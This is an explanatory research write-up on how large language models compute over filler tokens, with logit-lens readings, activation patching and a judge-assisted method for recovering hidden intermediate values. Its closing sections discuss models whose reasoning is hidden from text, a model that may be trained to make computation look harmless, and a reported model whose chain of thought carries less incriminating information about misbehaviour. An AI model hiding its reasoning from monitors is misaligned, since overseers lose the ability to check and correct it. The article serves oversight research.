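Filler can raise a model's score even when the model does not work on the question at the filler positions. In one test on Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues blocked attention from the filler to everything before it, including the question. The model got 57.3% of the products right without filler. Adding a count as filler raised this to 60.9% with normal attention and 60.7% with attention blocked. The blocked positions could not have worked on the question, so the small gain must have had another cause, such as a change in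 how the answer position spreads its attention. Showing that a model calculates over filler therefore requires evidence from its internal states.

### Four tasks on two open models

Brauer and colleagues provide such evidence for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large models with public weights. Each prompt contained five worked examples with filler, then a question, a row of filler and the word "Answer". The table shows accuracy with and without filler.

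| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not tested |
| Sum of two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Letter of a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

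The equation columns are not comparable between models because Kimi received an easier version. Both models gained most on the equations, the only task that requires no recall, since the prompt supplies every number. DeepSeek's overall gain on sums of two facts was small, but with counting filler about 9% of its answers changed from wrong to right, so a good many others must have changed from right to wrong.

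On the first task, dots, counts and the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences gave about ten points less. Filler placed before the question did not help, as one would expect if the model uses the filler positions to process the question, because those positions cannot attend to later text. The effect is not universal in models of this size. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on letters but not on addition.

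DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 were not trained with reinforcement learning to produce chains of thought, but Kimi K2.5 was. When Brauer and colleagues suppressed its written reasoning, filler raised its accuracy from 39% to 48% on sums of two facts and from 31% to 46% on equations. The model could also write the filler itself. In the 71% of attempts where it followed the format, its accuracy on the equations was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with a count to 25.

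### One addition, from the first number to the sum

Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 to add two atomic numbers, such as those of iridium (77) and bromine (35), and put ten dots after the question. They applied the logit lens at every layer and position and checked which number ranked highest. Across the 244 sums the model got right, the two atomic numbers and their sum tended to appear in different places.

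The first number, here 77, was clearest at the label "Filler:" just before the dots, in layer 50, where it ranked first in 78.7% of the examples. The second, 35, was clearest at one of the dots, in layer 51, where it ranked first in 57.8%. The sum, 112, was clearest at the position that produces the answer, in layer 59 of about 60, where it ranked first in 88.5%.

The two facts were therefore far apart in the token sequence but at nearly the same layer. The model seems to have kept them at separate positions and added them in later layers, which extra positions make possible. Without dots, the sum could still be read at the answer position, but the signals for the two atomic numbers were weak and did not occupy separate positions.

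The model's attention changed correspondingly. Without filler, the answer position's attention to the question peaked at 15.8% in layer 40. With filler, that share fell to 3% or 4% in the same layer, while 13% went to a row of ten dots and 18% to a row of a hundred. The dots attended to the question and to one another, so information could pass from the question through the dots to the answer.

Brauer and colleagues also used the equations to compare filler with a chain of thought. In a written solution, each intermediate value became readable just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values appeared in the same order through the layers as in an immediate answer, but were spread over many positions. This suggests that filler gives the model a wider version of its usual single pass rather than a silent chain of thought. The comparison uses averages for one task.

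If Gemini 3 Pro works similarly, counting to 300 did not give it more sequential steps. The extra positions may have made each lookup more reliable, or let each lookup finish in an earlier layer, leaving more layers for the next lookup. Outside researchers cannot check this because they have no access to Gemini's internal states.

### Moving the dots' contents to another question

Brauer and colleagues used a form of activation patching to test whether the answer depends on these values. They ran the model on one question, the donor, and copied the attention keys and values at its filler positions into a run on a second question. They left everything else in the second run unchanged, including the question.

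On the first task, the two questions added the same number to different facts. With a hundred dots, the donor's answer typically rose from 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. On the equations, the donor's answer rose from 236th place to 15th. The model changed its answer in 34.7% of cases but gave the donor's in only 6.4%, so most of the changes were to some other number.

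For sums of two facts, Brauer and colleagues tested whether the positions where the lens finds a number matter. They paired questions that shared the second element and differed in the first, and used 50 dots, which made 53 filler positions. Copying all 53 raised the donor's answer by 70 places in the ranking. Copying only the 12 positions where the first number was often readable raised it by 65. Copying the other 41 raised it by 12 and never made the model give the donor's answer. Results for the second number were similar, with 16 positions accounting for 85% of the shift.

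This is good evidence that DeepSeek V3 uses what it computes at the dots. The blocked-attention result came from a different model and task, so both findings can be correct. However, complete swaps were rare. The original question was still in the prompt, and the answer position could attend to it directly, so the dots were probably one of several routes to the answer.

### Facts retrieved but not added

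The same readings show where a calculation went wrong. When DeepSeek V3 gave a wrong sum, both atomic numbers were usually still present at the filler positions but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled both facts and failed to add them. With ten dots, the sum was among the two strongest numbers in 21.7% of correct runs and 2.0% of wrong ones. Kimi K2 showed the same pattern, with 11.2% and 0.7%.

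Part of this contrast is unsurprising, since the sum is the answer and a model about to give a different answer is unlikely to represent the sum strongly. It is more informative that the model still represented the two facts when it answered wrongly. They were the two strongest numbers in 55.4% of DeepSeek's wrong runs, compared with 34.0% of its correct ones, perhaps because the sum was no longer strong enough to displace one of them.

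Kimi sometimes failed questions about capitals at an earlier step. The capital's name was among Kimi's two strongest words in 57.5% of correct runs but only 41.6% of wrong ones, so Kimi had probably not recalled the city in some of the wrong runs. A wrong immediate answer alone would not show which step had failed.

### Recovering the values without knowing them

Brauer and colleagues had to know they were looking for 77 before they could find it in the dots. Someone monitoring a model would not know what to look for, so the researchers also built a procedure that starts from the internal states alone. It applies the logit lens at every filler position, in each layer of the second half of the network. It then subtracts from each token's probability that token's average for the same layer and position across all examples, which removes tokens that are always prominent. It adds up the resulting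 scores over these layers and positions and keeps the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Another language model, which sees neither the question nor the answer, reads this list and guesses which numbers or names the first model was working with.

The next table shows how often the procedure found the intermediate values when the model's answer was correct. The first figure, computed without a judge, counts cases where the values were among the two strongest tokens of the right type. The second counts cases where they were among Claude Sonnet 4.6's first two guesses.

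| Task | Model | No judge | With judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

With the judge, recovery ranged from 82% to 94%. To test whether the judge was guessing from what such tasks usually involve, Brauer and colleagues gave it the list from a different question, and its accuracy fell to about 1%.

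They then tested what the judge used from the right list. When they kept only the numbers in the lists for sums of two facts, the judge's accuracy dropped from 82.3% to 36.4% for DeepSeek, about the same as with no judge, and from 90.0% to 73.1% for Kimi. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, accuracy fell to 39.2% for DeepSeek and 28.2% for Kimi. They conclude that the judge mostly selects among numbers already in the list, using words such as the names of elements as a guide.

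But 39.2% is far too high for guessing. The judge probably converted element names from the original question into atomic numbers itself, so its scores on this task overstate how much of the model's own arithmetic the procedure recovered. The equations avoid this problem because the variables have meaningless names and the judge adds almost nothing. In more than 80% of the equation cases, the procedure found a value that the model had computed, with no help from context.

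The readings do not seem to depend much on the precision of the weights or the reading method. Most of the analysis used copies of the models compressed to about four bits per weight, but a more precise copy of DeepSeek gave similar results for sums of two facts. A Jacobian lens gave the same three values at the same layers and positions, with success rates within about two points.

### Hidden computation and unreadable computation

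A reader who has only the text sees a row of dots and then an answer, so computation over filler tokens is hidden from them. Brauer and colleagues show that hidden computation can still be readable from the model's internal states. For their four tasks, a fairly simple method recovers most of the values that the text leaves out.

This method of reading hidden computation requires access to the model's internal states, so a company can use it on its own models, but a customer who receives only text cannot.

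The tasks were also favourable to the method. Each had an intermediate value that a single number or name could express, and the models had no incentive to hide it. The logit lens may miss a plan, a probability estimate or anything else that no short list of words captures, just as the Jacobian lens missed Sonnet 4.5's count of line length. Brauer and colleagues leave open whether their method would work on a model trained to make its computation look harmless.

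Designs that add depth could make a model's internal steps harder to follow. The reported use of a looped transformer in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra alarmed several safety experts. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), they mainly feared that other companies would copy the design and extend it until humans could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

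In September, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This alone does not show that Astra reasons more within a forward pass. The system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability by how much incriminating information about misbehaviour the chain of thought contains. A model can reduce that amount by choosing its words more carefully, and OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over what it writes there. A test of forward-pass reasoning would compare the two models' immediate answers to questions that need several dependent steps.
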